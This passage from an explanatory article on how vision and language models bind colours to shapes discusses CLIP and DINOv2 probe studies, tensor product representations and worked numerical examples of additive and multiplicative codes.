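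These results are for scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, the edited embedding led to the right scene only 38% of the time, and only 10% in a larger CLIP model. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the shared concept makes it harder to remove one object without disturbing the other. They also used an image generator to make more realistic pictures of pairs of patterned objects, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. For these, the edited embedding led to the right scene out of 625 in 68% of cases.

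### From concepts to new objects

A sum of object vectors explains how CLIP can represent a new pair of familiar objects, but not where the vector for an unfamiliar object would come from. Uselis and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' concept values. They left some objects out of training and tested on scenes containing only those objects.

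The predicted embeddings had the right colours and shapes but the wrong pairing. Probes on these embeddings scored 97% for concept values and 17% for objects with CLIP's images, 100% and 21% with captions, and 100% and 10% with DINOv2's images. Two other standard prediction methods did no better. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines concepts differently for each object, almost as if it had memorised them. The small number of objects may also have contributed, since CLEVR has only 24 colour–shape pairs and PUG:SPARE has 96.

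They argue that this complexity probably stops the image and text encoders from representing new objects in matching ways. This explains well why the linear repair fails on brown cubes when they are missing from training. It explains less well why the original CLIP confuses everyday objects such as red cubes, which were probably in its training data. Koishigarina and colleagues offer a simpler reason for that confusion: a bag of words is usually enough to match a caption to its image, so CLIP's training puts little pressure on the two encoders to align how they pair attributes with objects.

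To test whether the failure is inevitable, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch, one for scenes and one for queries about objects or concept values. Both received lists of tokens instead of pictures. The test scenes again contained only objects that had not appeared in training.

Recognition of single concept values generalised early, but recognition of whole objects required training on a larger share of the possible combinations. With 400 possible objects, object recognition became accurate after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most cases, but with 125,000, accuracy was below chance at 30% and nearly perfect at 40%. As in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments with modular tasks, a smaller share of the combinations was enough when the space was larger.

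Besides coverage, these transformers differed from CLIP in their training queries, which included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Training therefore directly rewarded learning the pairing. The experiment shows that an embedding model can learn to bind unseen combinations, but not that additional ordinary captions would be enough for CLIP to do so.

### Multiplying concepts within an object

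In the transformers that generalised, the interaction between concepts followed a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues fitted three formulas to the scene embeddings. The first added up concept vectors, and it failed to recognise held-out objects. The second also multiplied the concepts within each object:

$$z = \sum_{\text{objects}} \big( u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour}} \odot v_{\text{shape}} \big)$$

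Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the $v$ vectors also depended on the object's position.

A single coordinate shows why this works. Let $v$ be 1 for red and for square, and −1 for blue and for circle. The product of an object's two values is then 1 for a red square or a blue circle, and −1 for a red circle or a blue square. A scene with a red square and a blue circle sums to 1 + 1 = 2, while a scene with a red circle and a blue square sums to −1 − 1 = −2.

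The rule also predicts the values for unseen combinations. The value for a blue circle equals the value for a blue square times the value for a red circle, divided by the value for a red square, which gives (−1)(−1)/1 = 1. This is the fourth-corner rule with multiplication and division instead of addition and subtraction. The interaction term is large, but the network doesn't have to memorise it for each combination.

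Product formulas recovered the held-out objects. The third formula, which multiplied the concepts of both objects together, worked best, especially when there were many possible objects. Objects in these networks therefore interact somewhat, and a sum over objects is only an approximation. Across about 500 trained transformers, those that generalised better fitted this formula better. On CLIP and DINOv2, the same formula recovered the concept values but almost none of the held-out objects.

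### Tensor product representations

The idea of binding by multiplication is much older than CLIP. Paul Smolensky proposed *tensor product representations* in the late 1980s. They bind a *filler* (a piece of content) to a *role* (its place in a structure) by multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. In this example, the colours are fillers and the shapes are roles:

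1. **Choose vectors.** Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1). Let the square's role be (1, 0) and the circle's role (1, 1).
2. **Bind.** Each product is a table, with one row per filler coordinate and one column per role coordinate:

$$\text{red} \otimes \text{square} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

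3. **Add.** The scene is the sum of its bound pairs. The swapped scene, on the right, gets a different table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

4. **Unbind.** To find the square's colour, take a vector whose dot product is 1 with the square's role and 0 with the circle's. Here it is (1, −1). Multiplying the first table by it gives (1, 0), which is red. Multiplying the second gives (0, 1), which is blue.

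Step 4 works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, and it is a linear operation, so a linear probe can perform it.

The similarity between two bound pairs is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles. In this example, the red square and the red circle have a dot product of 1 × 1 = 1, so a readout trained on one transfers to the other. If the two roles were at right angles, the product would be zero and nothing would transfer, so multiplication alone doesn't guarantee recombination. In the extreme case, where every colour and every shape has its own unit, binding produces exactly the local code.

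Tensor products extend the additive account. If we treat "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle" as separate concepts, the sum in step 3 is an ordinary additive representation. Tensor products add a rule for constructing its concept vectors. Red as the colour of the square and red as the colour of the circle have different vectors, but both come from the same vector for red.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested how well this form fits trained networks. They fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear map to a frozen network's embeddings. For recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, the average $R^2$ was 0.94. When they replaced the real embedding with the fitted one, the decoder's output was correct 99.97% of the time.

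They also used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. Three text-embedding models reached an $R^2$ of 0.90–0.94. For three language models, they fitted the activation at the full stop and got 0.64–0.74. These values may be lower because training doesn't specifically optimise that activation to represent the whole sentence.

These scores support addition across roles more than multiplication within them. The fit for the recurrent networks used 64-dimensional fillers for 20 tokens, and the fit for the embedding model ModernBERT used 128-dimensional fillers for 82 words. With that many dimensions, the final linear map can give every word–role pair any vector, so a plain sum with a separate, unconstrained vector for each pair, such as "actor as subject" or "actor as object", would fit equally well. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory experiment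 in which the fit extended to word–role pairs outside its training data. This is better evidence for shared fillers, because a model with a separate vector for each pair could not predict the vector for a pair it had not seen.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects what a language model does. Researchers often copy an activation from one sentence into the model's run on another and see whether its answer changes. Here, they calculated one activation from the other by swapping the subject's bound vector. The effects on the answers correlated with those of ordinary copying at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

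Earlier evidence for tensor products was mixed. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* cites a largely negative study of CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

### Crowded scenes and the limits of linear probes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits instead of accuracy. Let $O$ be a list of which objects are present in a scene, and $Z$ the network's representation. The binding information is

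$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe underestimates the binding information. They also calculate how much information is left after subtracting what $Z$ reveals about which colours and shapes are present.

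The study examined DINOv2, which produces one vector for each small patch of an image and a *summary token* for the whole image. Each scene contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes.

| Probe | Input | Binding information found | Beyond colours and shapes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | summary token | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| quadratic | summary token | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| deep network | summary token | 48.5% | 42.4% |
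| attention with quadratic readout | all patches | 92.2% | 94.1% |

One would therefore conclude from a linear probe alone that the summary token contains almost no pairing information, but a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, recovers a substantial amount. This is consistent with the high accuracy of the linear probes on CLIP, because those scenes had two objects instead of 18. But a linear probe would find every object if the summary token were a clean sum of 64 independent object vectors, so that description seems to fail for DINOv2 in crowded scenes.

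Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe with shared parts. It scores a red square by multiplying a projection for red by a projection for squares, and it uses the same red projection for every red object. This probe had a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probe and recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9. Most of the information the quadratic probe recovered is therefore accessible through a product of colour and shape. Testing the shared probe on colour–shape pairs missing from its training data would show whether it generalises to new combinations.

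The figures for the summary token may overstate binding. The correction removes information about which colours and shapes are present, but not about how many objects have each. Any set of counts allows at most 297,200 arrangements of the 18 objects, or about 18.2 bits of uncertainty. Exact counts would therefore provide at least 14.7 of the 32.9 bits that remain after the correction, and the deep probe recovered only 13.9. So a summary token that encoded only the counts of colours and shapes, and not their pairings, could in principle have scored as well.

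Working with patches avoids most of this difficulty. When an object was present, the attention probe nearly always gave the most weight to a patch that showed it. The binding problem doesn't arise in a patch that shows only one object, so an additive code for colour and shape is enough.

A model that receives every patch can still make binding errors if it attends to the wrong ones. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied this in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They compared the similarities between its representations of coloured letters with two ideal patterns. The correlation was 0.93 with a compositional code, in which letters that share a colour or shape are moderately similar, and 0.63 with a conjunctive code, in which every pair of different letters is equally dissimilar. If sharing one feature gives a similarity of exactly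 one half, a perfectly compositional code for their 16 letters would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so the 0.63 isn't a sign of a partly conjunctive code.

Such a code makes it hard to search for a green T among green Ls and red Ts. An item's attention weight grows exponentially with its score, which measures how well it matches the query. If each matching feature adds 1 to the score, the green T scores 2 and each distractor scores 1. With 49 distractors, the target would receive only about 5% of the attention. Haputhanthri and colleagues did find that Qwen's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

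They then trained the model to point to the objects one at a time, writing down each one's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. A second version learned to answer directly. Both were almost perfect when the scene contained one target, as in training, but only the pointing version worked with more targets. On a counting task where training scenes had at most ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing version generalised well.

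The targets in the search test were colour–letter combinations that had never been targets in training, though they may well have appeared as distractors. The pointing version was also trained on more detailed answers, so serial attention may not explain all of its advantage. Even so, Haputhanthri and colleagues show that a model can avoid binding errors by processing objects one at a time rather than encoding a whole scene in one vector.

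### Does binding refute the geometric account?

A sum of separate colour and shape vectors can't represent a scene with several objects, because it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. The additive account can still hold for a single object, where there is nothing to mix up. CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes are also roughly additive when the parts being added are whole objects. The probes that succeeded on new pairs of familiar objects were recombining whole objects.

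Binding still conflicts with the strictest form of the account. The theorem on stable readouts requires exactly additive embeddings for single objects. If a network with such embeddings represented a scene by summing its objects' embeddings, it couldn't represent which attribute belongs to which object.

A small departure from additivity resolves the conflict. Give each corner of the earlier square a third coordinate equal to $g$ times the product of the first two:

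| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (1, 1, $g$) | (1, −1, −$g$) |
| **blue** | (−1, 1, −$g$) | (−1, −1, $g$) |

The scene with a red square and a blue circle is now at (0, 0, 2$g$), and the swapped scene is at (0, 0, −2$g$), so they are distinct for any nonzero $g$.

A maximum-margin colour readout trained on every object except the blue circle classifies the blue circle correctly as long as $g$ is below about 0.71. The same limit applies whichever object is left out. At that limit, the additive part still accounts for 80% of the variance. If $g$ is 1, the four objects are equally far apart, as in a local code, and the readout classifies the blue circle as red.

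One embedding can therefore support both recombination and binding if the product is present but weak. As with the modified square, only the theorem's stability requirement fails. But noise can easily hide a weak product, especially when many other objects add their own vectors to the same sum.
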